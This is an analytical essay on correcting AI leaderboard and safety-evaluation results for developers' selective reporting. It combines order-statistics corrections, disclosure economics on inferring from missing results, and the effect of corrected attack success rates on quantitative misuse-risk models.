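Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many variants a developer could have tested before its lead over a rival stops being convincing. The calculation has these steps:

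1. Divide the published lead by its standard error to get z. Without selection, z above 1.645 supports the claim that the developer's model is better.
2. Assume the worst case in which the claim is false, where every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival. Weaker variants would be less likely to produce a large lead by luck.
3. Choose the lowest correlation ρ that any two variants' scores might have, and estimate the correlation ρ_b between the published model and the rival. Every variant's lead subtracts the same rival's score, so the leads have correlation r = 1 − (1 − ρ)/(2(1 − ρ_b)).
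4. Calculate the probability that the best of k such leads is above z.
5. Find the largest k for which this probability is at most 5%, and repeat for other values of ρ.

Nobody outside the company knows ρ, so the answer is a curve over its possible values. If the leads were independent, the probability in step 4 would be 1 − Φ(z)ᵏ, and a lead with z = 2.61 would remain statistically significant with 11 variants. Using the lowest correlation matters because an average could hide one unusual variant, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score.

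That z of 2.61 belongs to the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. Yang and Chen report these limits for it:

| Lowest correlation between variants | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.707 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants the claim survives, allowing for error in ρ_b | 11 | 13 | 20 | 82 | 100 or more |
| Variants it survives, also allowing for error in the standard error | 7 | 8 | 11 | 30 | 100 or more |

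The result would hold after correcting for 27 variants with both allowances only if the correlation were at least 0.849. The comparable public model families that Yang and Chen measured each had a lowest correlation of 0.792 or less. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that this model's developer tested that many variants.

Hidden variants hardly matter for most of the leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases in which one provider's model ranked directly above another provider's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better, even if nobody had hidden anything. The median z was 0.17, and two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large, in a given direction, about 43% of the time. Of the three remaining claims, two failed once the analysis allowed for 27 variants with correlations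 of at least 0.56. The third lay outside the range where the statistical model applies, though it passed a cruder correction that works for any correlation. On the second version of the leaderboard, a claim with z = 3.01 survived every adjustment in the main analysis.

The method does not produce a corrected score. A claim that passes shows only that at least one of the developer's variants, not necessarily the published one, is better than the rival. The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants in advance, so it does not cover a developer that builds each new variant after seeing how the last one scored.

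### Measuring the correlation

The correlation is hard to estimate even when all the variants are public. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and compared their answers question by question on two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90 when pooled over all questions, but 0.46 for the score a leaderboard would rank, which weights the two benchmarks equally.

The gap arises because the benchmarks differ in size. MMLU has 14,042 questions on academic subjects and GSM8K has 1,319 mathematics problems, so the pooled figure mostly reflects MMLU, where the versions correlate at 0.94. But GSM8K has a noisier average because it is smaller, so it produces 91% of the sampling variance in the combined score, and the versions correlate at only 0.40 there. In the earlier example with 500 items and 27 variants, using 0.90 instead of 0.46 would cut the estimated inflation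 from 3.3 points to 1.4.

The answer also depends on what the analyst treats as random. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks instead of single questions, the correlation of the ranked score rose from 0.46 to 0.92. This choice matters as much as the number of variants. It depends on whether the reader cares about these subjects or about academic knowledge in general, so it can't be determined from the data.

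### Luck among the models on display

Even if each developer tests only one model and publishes its score, the top scores on a leaderboard are inflated, because ranking many noisy scores favors the lucky ones. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation from the published results alone. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 real software problems. The snapshot it used covered 173 models, two of which tied for first place at 79.2%.

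Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed data as if they were the whole population. They draw 268 tasks from the 500 at random, with replacement, rank all the models again, and record how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. The average excess over 5,000 repetitions measures how much a winner gains from luck on 268 tasks. Multiplying it by √(268/500) converts it to the scale of the full benchmark. The samples must have fewer than 500 tasks because the ordinary bootstrap, which draws samples as large as the original data, can fail when several models are nearly tied.

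For SWE-bench Verified the correction is 0.9 points, which lowers the leading score to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 models, including the two leaders, in a top tier that cannot be ranked from the data. Across 14 benchmarks the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

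Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. On average, the first-place score was 2.38 points too high before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. In simulations with known true scores, the winner's average error fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error in a single simulated leaderboard fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, so the correction is much better at removing the average bias than at giving the right score for one model.

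The bootstrap cannot correct for variants that never appeared on the leaderboard, and Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases outside its scope. If the developer of the leading model had picked it as the highest scorer among ten equally good variants with errors correlated at 0.9, that selection alone would have added about 0.9 points to its score, as much as the bootstrap's whole correction.

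### When developers search on the test itself

Developers also revise a model's instructions, score each version on a benchmark and keep the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, by Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026), proposes a correction for this search. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes questions that the search did not use. The developer repeatedly splits these questions in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure the weighted performance, and averages the results over the splits. A bootstrap gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the weights.

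The result estimates how well a procedure for choosing candidates performs on new questions, but the candidate the developer picked may perform differently. In the main experiments the weights were nearly equal. Two candidates scoring 50% and 60% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average. The statistical guarantee also requires smooth weights, so it doesn't cover choosing only the top candidate.

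Hu and Tang measured the inflation by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping any version that scored better on a small test. They then compared the final score with accuracy on up to 600 questions that the process never used. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. For changes accepted in the first round, the theory predicted the average inflation well (9.0 points against an observed 9.1 with 16 questions), but it was several points off for individual tasks.

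Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

The methods differ in which selection they address and who could use them:

| Method | Selection it addresses | What it requires | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Chen | Hidden variants from one developer | Question-level results for two published models, and an assumed correlation | Number of variants a claim survives |
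| Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues | Luck in ranking published models | Question-level results for all published models | A lower score for the leader |
| Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues | Search over instructions or programs | The shortlist and unused questions | Performance of a selection procedure on new questions |
| Hu and Tang's check | Repeated rewriting on one test | The first and last versions and unused questions | An improvement without average bias |

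Outsiders can use the first two methods on public leaderboards. The other two normally require the developer's cooperation, because only the developer has the candidates.

### Picking the lowest attack success rate

For safety results, the best score is usually the lowest. The formula works the same way with a minus sign:

expected lowest rate = θ − σ√(1 − ρ) κₖ

With a true attack success rate of 30% and 84 attempts per variant, the standard error σ is 5 points. The lowest measured rate among 27 equally safe variants would average 20% if their errors were independent and 26.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.9.

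When attacks rarely succeed, the normal approximation fails, but an exact calculation is easy. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed and a developer makes 200 independent attempts on each variant. A single variant has a 13% chance of blocking all of them. Among 27 variants with independent results, the chance that at least one does is 98%. If the developer picked a variant with zero successes in 200 attempts from among 27, correcting for that choice raises the 95% upper limit on the true success rate from 1.5% to 3.1%. The corrected limit holds even if the variants' results are correlated, because it comes from dividing the 5% error rate by 27.

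Yang and Chen's question also applies to framework thresholds. Suppose a developer's threshold is 30% and it publishes a rate of 20% from 84 attempts. The standard error at the threshold is 5 points, so the result is two standard errors below it. The result would survive selection from two tries if their errors were independent, and from about six if the errors correlated at 0.9. This comparison has no rival model, so ρ_b drops out and r equals ρ.

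No one has published measurements of ρ for safety results. In Yang and Chen's experiments on academic questions and mathematics problems, the median correlation of the ranked score was between 0.42 and 0.58 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.81 for variants trained on people's preferences between answers. If a developer changes the safety training between variants, the variants may disagree most on the requests that a safety evaluation contains, which would make ρ lower and the inflation larger.

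The inflation can also make a risk estimate more cautious. A developer that tries several ways of drawing out a dangerous capability and reports the highest score will slightly overstate what the model can do.

These corrections all remove luck from a score, but none accounts for the developer choosing among settings whose true rates differ. In the invented example used earlier, attack success rates average 30% across settings, the true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the standard error is 5 points. If the developer publishes only the lowest of ten results, the published rate will average 5.7%. Repeating that evaluation with fresh attempts would give 8.1% on average, which is the right rate for that setting. An attacker who can choose one of the other nine settings would succeed much more often.

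## What should be inferred when a result is not reported?

The corrections described so far assume that a developer's rule for choosing which results to publish is fixed. But developers know that readers may draw conclusions from what is missing, and if readers penalize omissions, developers have a reason to change the rule and publish more. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly in settings where sellers know more than buyers about a product. Unlike selection models, their models also help readers decide what to conclude when a particular result is missing.

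### The case for assuming the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see from its size that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the label says "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and got a higher price. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best to state the true number.

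Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose readers think that a model's attack success rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and they know that the developer has measured it. If readers assumed that silent developers had a rate of 50%, every developer with a lower rate would publish. The silent ones would then average 75%, so developers with rates between 50% and 75% would publish too, and readers would raise their estimate for the remaining silent developers to 87.5%. After ten rounds, only about one developer in a thousand would still be silent.

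The argument needs several premises, and system cards strain most of them:

1. The developer has the result, and readers know that it does.
2. Readers can check a published result at no cost, so the developer can't lie. Outsiders rarely have enough information to check a system card.
3. Publishing costs the developer nothing.
4. Readers know which results the developer would rather hide. On tests of dangerous capabilities, that could be either the high scores or the low ones.
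5. Readers draw the sceptical conclusion and act on it. If customers and regulators treat a silent developer like an average one, a developer with a bad result gains by staying silent.

Grossman's argument does not require buyers to have experience with the seller, so it would apply even to a developer's first model.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom pointed out that this result assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested modelling a buyer who cannot verify how much data the salesman has, but did not pursue it.

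### When readers can't tell whether the test was run

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so they can't tell a manager withholding bad news from one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but not low quality, and buyers can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. Shishkin (2023) gives the example of a drug company that may not have its trial results when the regulator has to decide.

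Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance that a new model crosses a danger threshold is 30% before anyone sees a result, and that developers report 40% of the crossings they find and 90% of the non-crossings. If everyone knows that the developer ran the test, a hidden crossing occurs in 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of all cases, and an unreported non-crossing in 0.70 × 0.10 = 7%. The chance of a crossing, given silence, is

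0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 72%

Now suppose the developer runs the test only half the time, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is. Readers then see no result for 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the models that cross and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of those that don't. The chance becomes

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.55) = 38%

The table repeats the calculation for other reporting rates, still with 90% of non-crossings reported.

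| Share of crossings reported | Test certainly run | Test run 90% of the time | Test run half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 69% | 44% |
| 40% | 72% | 59% | 38% |
| 70% | 56% | 45% | 34% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A 10% chance that the developer never ran the test lowers the 72% probability of a crossing to 59%. Developers who run the test usually report non-crossings, so even a few untested models add substantially to the unreported cases where the model would not have crossed the threshold.

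How much to infer from silence also depends on absolute reporting rates, which selection models can't estimate from published results. The 40% and 90% in the example give a relative publication probability ω of 0.44. Reporting rates of 4% and 9% give the same ω, but silence would then raise the chance of a crossing only from 30% to 31%, even if the test was certainly run.

However, a developer may skip a test because it suspects the result would be bad. Suppose such a developer tests 30% of the models that would cross the threshold and 70% of those that wouldn't. It then tests 58% of models overall, and a missing result raises the chance of a crossing to 50%.

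### How developers respond to sceptical readers

The 40% and 90% would not last if Grossman's premises held. A developer whose model stayed below the threshold would always report the result, so if everyone knew the test had been run, silence would prove that the model had crossed the threshold. If the developer runs the test half the time and hides every crossing, the chance of a crossing given silence is 46%.

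With a continuous score, developers settle on a cutoff. Take the attack success rate that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and let t be the chance that the developer has measured it. At the cutoff c, the developer is indifferent between publishing c and letting readers assume the average rate of all silent developers, tested or not. Solving for c as a fraction gives

c = (1 − √(1 − t)) / t

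When t, the probability that a result exists, is 0.5, developers publish rates below 59% and hide higher ones. This cutoff rises to 76% when t is 0.9 and to 91% when t is 0.99. So unravelling is incomplete even when readers are almost sure that a result exists.

A weight-function model represents this behaviour as a step, with ω equal to zero above the cutoff. But the cutoff depends on what readers believe, so a developer may move it when readers become better informed. An analyst who estimates the cutoff from last year's system cards could get it wrong for this year's.

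### Choosing which results to show

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. A reader of a system card can do the same if they know how many evaluations the developer ran. Suppose a developer ran ten and reports attack success rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% for four of them. If the other six rates are all at least 20%, the average of the ten is at least 17%, compared with 12.5% for the four reported.

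A selected result can even be more informative than a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees n random results with one who sees the n best of k. The evaluator does better with the selected results when the noise is normal, because the best of many draws varies less than a single draw, but does worse when the noise is exponential, with a long tail of unusually favourable results.

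The developer in the earlier example publishes only the lowest of ten attack success rates. That rate averages 5.7%, while the true mean is 30%, so a reader who knows there were ten evaluations can add 24.3 points. The corrected figure estimates the mean with a typical error of 9.3 points, compared with 15.8 points for one evaluation picked at random. But a reader who thought there were only three would add 13.4 points and get 19% on average.

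This advantage exists only if the developer always publishes its best result. Di Tillio and colleagues find that truncation, in which the evaluator sees only results beyond a fixed cutoff, harms the evaluator when the noise is normally distributed. Truncation occurs, for example, when a developer publishes only results below a framework threshold.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, finds that a biased researcher has to do more research when readers cannot see how much was done, and in equilibrium discloses all the results. The extra research can benefit society, so a rule that forces disclosure can do harm by reducing it. In other cases the researcher withholds evidence, which strengthens the argument for such a rule.

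Herresthal (2020) finds that when a decision maker can observe testing, the tester may stop early even though further tests could benefit both sides. Under some conditions, the decision maker is strictly better off if testing is hidden. Similarly, a developer that has to announce each test might avoid a dangerous-capability test that it would have run in private. These results come from models with particular assumptions, so they justify checking how developers respond to a disclosure rule, but not rejecting the rule.

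### What an inspector can detect

In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) study a researcher who compares a new algorithm with an old one on many data sets and publishes the most favorable comparisons. With 20 data sets and no real improvement, the chance that at least one comparison reaches significance at the 5% level is 64%. Requiring more published comparisons makes the problem worse. If the researcher publishes ten out of 30, an average improvement of 0.52 standard deviations is enough for significance, and the best ten average about 1.1 by chance even when the new algorithm is no better.

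They propose an inspector who draws fresh data sets at random after publication, runs the same comparison and tests whether the published average is significantly higher than the new one. In a trial on 66 real data sets, gradient boosting beat logistic regression on average. A researcher could claim the opposite, with a p-value of 0.0026, by publishing results from only the five data sets that most favoured logistic regression. The inspector, also using five data sets, detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 random draws.

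The inspector has to sample from all the evaluations the developer could have reported. In the invented example with 50 published results, rerunning only those evaluations revealed almost nothing about the selection. An inspector who ran 50 new evaluations from the same range as the original 80 would detect the selection about 82% of the time, compared with about 41% for an inspector who ran ten.

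An inspector can also change what a developer publishes by finding out which tests it ran. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. In the example with a cutoff of 59%, the cutoff rises to about 72% if readers learn half the time that a silent developer ran the test, because a silent developer then risks being grouped with those that withheld bad results.

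### Silence for a good reason

Publishing a result can harm even an honest developer, perhaps by revealing its methods to competitors. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) find that when disclosure is costly, managers disclose only sufficiently favourable news, even if investors know that they are informed. Suppose that attack success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and that publishing a rate harms a developer as much as an extra 10 points on the rate would. Developers with rates above 80% then stay silent, although readers know that they have a result and correctly assume that the withheld rates average 90%.

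For biological risk, publishing details can harm the public by helping an attacker. This is a good reason to leave out the pathogen, the protocol and the model's answers, but a weaker reason to leave out whether the model crossed the threshold, which would help an attacker much less. Grossman's reasoning still applies to a vague verdict. When Meta reported no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1, a fully sceptical reader would have assumed the largest uplift that Meta would not call meaningful.

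Whether a stated reason should reassure readers depends on how often a developer with something to hide would give the same reason. In the earlier example of a test that everyone knows took place, suppose that a security review blocks 5% of results regardless of outcome. If an outside body confirms that a missing result is one of these, the chance of a crossing goes back to 30%, since the review blocks crossings and non-crossings at the same rate. The chance for an unexplained missing result then rises from 72% to 82.5%, because the review can no longer be the explanation.

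If nobody checks the reason, the developer can also cite security when it hides crossings for other reasons. If it does so for half of those crossings, an unreported result that it attributes to security has a 74% chance of being a crossing, slightly higher than when no reasons were given.

Even a truthful security reason for withholding a result can be evidence of a crossing. If reviewers block publication of 25% of crossings and 5% of non-crossings, because dangerous results contain more sensitive detail, then a confirmed security reason implies a 68% chance of a crossing.

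### How often crossings go unreported

The reporting rates of 40% and 90% are assumptions. Surveys of AI developers' disclosures can't replace them with measured rates, because counting unreported threshold crossings requires access to the unpublished results. Developers do report some crossings. For example, OpenAI published a virology score for GPT-6 Astra that was well above its own threshold.

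Drug regulators do have that access. If journals published trials at the same rates as the older antidepressant trials, learning that a trial was unpublished would raise the chance that its result was unfavourable from 30% to 91%. This figure applies only when readers know that the trial took place, as the FDA did.

For many AI models, readers know much less. The Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed publish safety results for so few models that a missing result is weak evidence about any particular model. The inference also depends on how long ago the model launched, because a result may appear after launch. If readers think there is a 50% chance on release day that a developer has finished a test, and a 90% chance a year later, the chance of a crossing that they should infer from a missing result rises from 38% to 59%.

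## How much does the correction change a risk estimate?

To calculate the probability of harm, an analyst needs the corrected attack success rate and estimates of how many attacks people will attempt and how often an attempt that gets past a model's safeguards does damage. Analysts usually know the last two much less well than the published rate, which limits how much the correction can matter.

### How scores enter a risk model

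The research organisation SaferAI has built the most detailed models of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats risk as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, such as breaking into a network and then running malicious code there. Analysts estimate each factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics and case studies. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

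In their pilot study, Murray and colleagues did this for one step, creating and installing malware. They started from a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts raised this to 30–35% for the language models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench. Much of the disagreement was between two discussion groups. One thought a model that could solve hard hacking puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought the puzzles were weak evidence about real malware development, which involves many interconnected problems.

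*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Language models prompted to act as experts estimated the factors for all nine. For the ransomware attack, the increase in risk from AI calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase calculated from the models' estimates. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

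### From a published score to a model input

The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the modellers asked about only a few tasks per benchmark. They then matched each published score to one of those tasks. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a score of 55% on 37 Cybench tasks, and left out the others because of "infrastructure constraints". Murray and colleagues took 55% to mean about 20 solved tasks, assumed that the model would have failed the five missing ones, and lowered the score to 20 out of 42, or 48%. They ranked the tasks by how long the fastest human team took, and assumed that the model could solve the easiest 20. The simulated experts had given estimates for the 19th task but not the 20th, so Murray and colleagues used those for the 19th.

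They call the assumption about the missing tasks conservative, but it is conservative about what the model can do. To estimate risk cautiously, they would have to assume that the model solved those tasks. That would give 25 out of 42, or 60%, and the estimates for the 24th task would apply. In the version with human experts, who considered fewer tasks, the input would jump from the 11th task to the 24th. Using the original 55% would have changed nothing, because it falls between the same two tasks as 48%.

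A biased score therefore has no effect on these models until it crosses from one task level to the next, when it can change many factors at once. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, each tied to one of two benchmarks. If a score that is too low made every factor 10% too small, the total risk estimate would be 65% too small. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar problem: evaluations that fail to bring out a model's full abilities would lower the estimates in every risk model together, and the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other parameter.

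Selective publication may push these inputs the other way, since developers gain from publishing high capability scores. Murray and colleagues identify two errors in the data from the second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. The results overstate the AI's ability because they counted a task as solved if it succeeded in any of three attempts. The leaderboard also lacked newer models, which understates what the best ones could do. In a discussion under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online summary of the work, the modellers call their reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation". They are working on adding other evidence, such as simulated networks and records of incidents.

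All nine scenarios assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues explain that the models could include the probability of getting past the safeguards, but they omit it because attackers can still jailbreak even leading models. A published attack success rate would be a natural estimate of that probability.

### A small model with numbers

Suppose, in an invented model, that attackers make 100 independent attempts a year to misuse an AI system. Each attempt gets past the safeguards with probability r and then causes harm with probability q. An attempt has to pass both steps, so it does harm with probability rq, and the chance of at least one harm in a year is

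1 − (1 − rq)¹⁰⁰

For r, take the invented developer from earlier sections, whose published attack success rates average 22.4% although the true mean is 30%. The weight-function model gave a corrected mean for each assumed value of the relative publication probability ω. With these means, the yearly chance of harm is:

| Assumed ω | Corrected r | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
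| 1 (no selection) | 22.4% | 2.2% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 26.2% | 2.6% | 23% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 30.0% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 34.6% | 3.4% | 29% | 97% |

If q is 1%, correcting for the developer's actual selection raises the chance of harm from 20% to 26%. The expected number of harmful incidents rises by a third, from 0.22 to 0.30 a year. But if r stays at 30% and q varies from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of harm ranges from 3% to 95%. The number of attempts is also a guess, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 has almost the same effect as raising q tenfold.

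The weight-function model gave a 95% interval of about 23% to 37% for the true mean, r. If 0.1% to 10% is a 95% range for q, then r accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the logarithm of the expected number of incidents. The two would contribute equally only if the analyst could narrow q to about 0.8% to 1.3%. A hundredfold range for q may be too wide, but two sets of estimators for the same ransomware scenario already differed by more than a factor of ten. An analyst who wants a better estimate of the yearly chance of harm should therefore work on q, for example by running a human uplift trial, before refining the selection model.

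### When the correction decides the answer

The correction can matter more than q when someone has to compare the estimate with a threshold. Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold of 25% for the average attack success rate. The value of q doesn't affect whether the rate crosses that threshold. The published rate of 22.4% is below it, but the corrected rate is above it if ω is less than about 0.63.

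If the threshold applies to the risk itself, the correction changes the verdict only when the estimate is already close to the threshold. For a threshold of a 25% chance of harm a year and q = 1%, the verdict changes when ω falls below about 0.32. If q is 0.1% or 10%, the verdict is the same in every row of the table. Nuclear regulators in the United States use a risk threshold of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. AI developers mostly set thresholds on capabilities, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), their safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. When a threshold has no number, an analyst can't calculate whether a correction moves the estimate across it.

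Comparisons between developers also depend on the correction more than on q. Suppose one developer publishes every result, with an average attack success rate of 25%, while a second publishes selectively, so that its published results average 22.4% when its true mean is 30%. If both models face the same number of attempts and the same q, the first developer's model looks more dangerous, although the second developer's model is more dangerous in fact. An error in q cannot change this order because it raises or lowers both estimates together. A customer choosing between the two models would therefore need the correction even without any idea of the absolute risk.

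### The average attack and the best attack

The mean attack success rate is the right input if each attacker picks a method without knowing how well it works. But attackers can share methods, and then many of them will use the best one.

Suppose each of the 80 evaluations in the running example tested a different attack method. If the true success rates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the best method succeeds about 66% of the time. With q = 1%, the chance of harm is then 49%, compared with 26% for the average method. If half the attempts use the best method and the other half choose at random, the chance is about 38%. Using the best method's success rate instead of the average changes the estimate much more than correcting the average for selection does.

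The corrected mean does not determine the maximum either. If the true rates had the same mean of 30% but a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 80 methods would succeed only 42% of the time. A weight-function model also estimates this standard deviation, so an analyst could calculate the expected maximum from the fitted curve. But that calculation depends on the upper tail, where there are few results and the assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable. In the earlier invented example of a well-defended model, the eight attack success rates averaged 11%, but the highest was 45%.

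The highest published result is a simpler guide to risk than a corrected mean. In the running example, the developer publishes a quarter of the results above 30%, and the highest of these averages about 60%. Part of that is luck, as the true rate for that method averages about 57%. A reader who used the highest published result would be closer to the best method's 66% than one who corrected the mean to 30%. This works because the system card includes some of the bad results. If the developer published nothing above 30%, a reader could learn only the cutoff from the highest published result.

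Attackers can also choose between AI models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

The correction matters less when attackers can keep trying. If each of the 100 attempts includes ten independent tries at getting past the safeguards, at least one try succeeds 92% of the time when r is 22.4% and 97% of the time when r is 30%. With q = 1%, the chance of harm is 60% for the lower r and 62% for the higher. Assuming full access, as SaferAI does, gives 63%. However, if a model always refuses the same requests, repeating them doesn't help the attacker, and the correction matters as much as it does with a single try.

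Estimates of the size of the harm have a similar problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts for their uncertainty about average damage, which probably understates the total risk if rare catastrophes cause most of the harm. It recommends modelling those extreme cases separately. Correcting r does not make up for leaving them out.

### From a table to one distribution

A table with rows for different values of ω lets readers choose the row they find most plausible, but someone who needs a single figure has to assign a probability to each row. These probabilities are a prior, which represents how plausible each value of ω was before anyone looked at the results.

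Estimates of ω from other fields vary widely. In the meta-analyses that Mathur and VanderWeele studied, the average ω was about 0.85, which would correct the published 22.4% to 23.3% and give a 21% chance of harm when q is 1%. In the older antidepressant trials, ω was 0.40, counting every trial that reached a journal, which gives a corrected rate of 27.5% and a 24% chance of harm. In the economics experiments that Andrews and Kasy studied, ω was about 0.03, which gives a corrected rate of 40% and a 33% chance of harm. None of these estimates comes from AI developers, so a prior for ω should be wide enough to include all three.

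To see how the calculation works, suppose an analyst starts by giving each of the four values of ω in the table a probability of 25%. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how well that value explains the 50 published results. If the total spread is known and each ω gets its best-fitting mean, the results are 0.39 times as probable under ω = 0.5 as under ω = 0.25. The corresponding figures are 0.23 for ω = 0.1 and 0.02 for ω = 1. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%, the analyst has:

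| ω | Probability before the results | Probability after 50 results | Chance of harm if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 61% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 14% | 29% |

The last two columns form a single distribution for the risk, with an average of about 26%. With only 15 published results in the same pattern, the probabilities would be 11%, 28%, 37% and 24%, only a little different from the analyst's starting probabilities.

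The analyst can treat q in the same way. Giving q = 1% a probability of one half, and q = 0.1% and q = 10% a quarter each, raises the average chance of harm to 37% with the distribution for ω above. Without any correction for selection, it would be 33%. The chance of harm is about 3% if q = 0.1% and 95% if q = 10%, so readers should see these figures as well as the average.

The prior should also allow for ω above 1 if the developer may prefer to publish alarming results. At ω = 4, the corrected rate falls to about 15% and the chance of harm to 14% when q is 1%. Publishing the table with the distribution lets a reader who disagrees with the prior put different probabilities on the rows.

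### Counting selection twice

An expert who suspects that a developer left bad results out of a system card may already allow for them in an estimate. Suppose an expert reads the published average of 22.4%, suspects selection and estimates the true rate at 30%. If the analyst then applies the same correction again, multiplying by 30/22.4, the rate becomes 40%. The chance of harm when q is 1% rises from 26% to 33%, a larger increase than the first correction made.

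SaferAI mostly avoids this by asking its experts to estimate what attackers could do with a hypothetical AI that can solve tasks up to a certain level. The experts therefore have no reason to ask whether a developer's score is complete. Any correction for selection belongs in the later step that matches a real model's published score to a task level. Murray and colleagues' treatment of the five missing Cybench tasks is already such a correction, so an analyst who adds a selection model for omitted tasks should first remove that treatment.

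A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that experts should instead learn everything the AI can do and estimate the total yearly risk directly, because a chain of narrow estimates can miss important effects, such as defenders spending more once attacks increase. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. A direct estimate also makes double counting harder to avoid, because it combines the expert's views on selection, safeguards and everything else in one number.

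Experts sometimes discount a score for reasons other than selective publication. The sceptical group in the pilot study gave low estimates because it doubted that hacking puzzles resemble real attacks, a concern that would apply even if developers published every score. Correcting a score for selection before showing it to that group would not discount it twice for the same reason. The experts' written reasons can help to distinguish the two kinds of doubt.

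An analyst can also ask each expert for two estimates of r, one that assumes the published results are complete and one that does not, and then correct the first or use the second as it is. In the running example, an expert who answered 22% and 26% would be assuming an ω of about 0.5, and the analyst could use that value in the prior. Asking is safer than assuming that experts have adjusted for selection, since they don't always use the information they have. In the ransomware study, one expert apparently ignored the baseline figure provided and gave an estimate three times lower.

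## What disclosure would make the corrections reliable?

Analysts have to estimate or assume several quantities that developers already know, such as ω, the relative publication probability. Each method lacks something that a developer could disclose:

| Method | What the analyst lacks | What the developer could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-function models | ω and the cutoff for withholding results | The publication rule, and how many results on each side of the cutoff it obtained and published |
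| Heckman's model | The unpublished evaluations and their characteristics | A list of all evaluations run |
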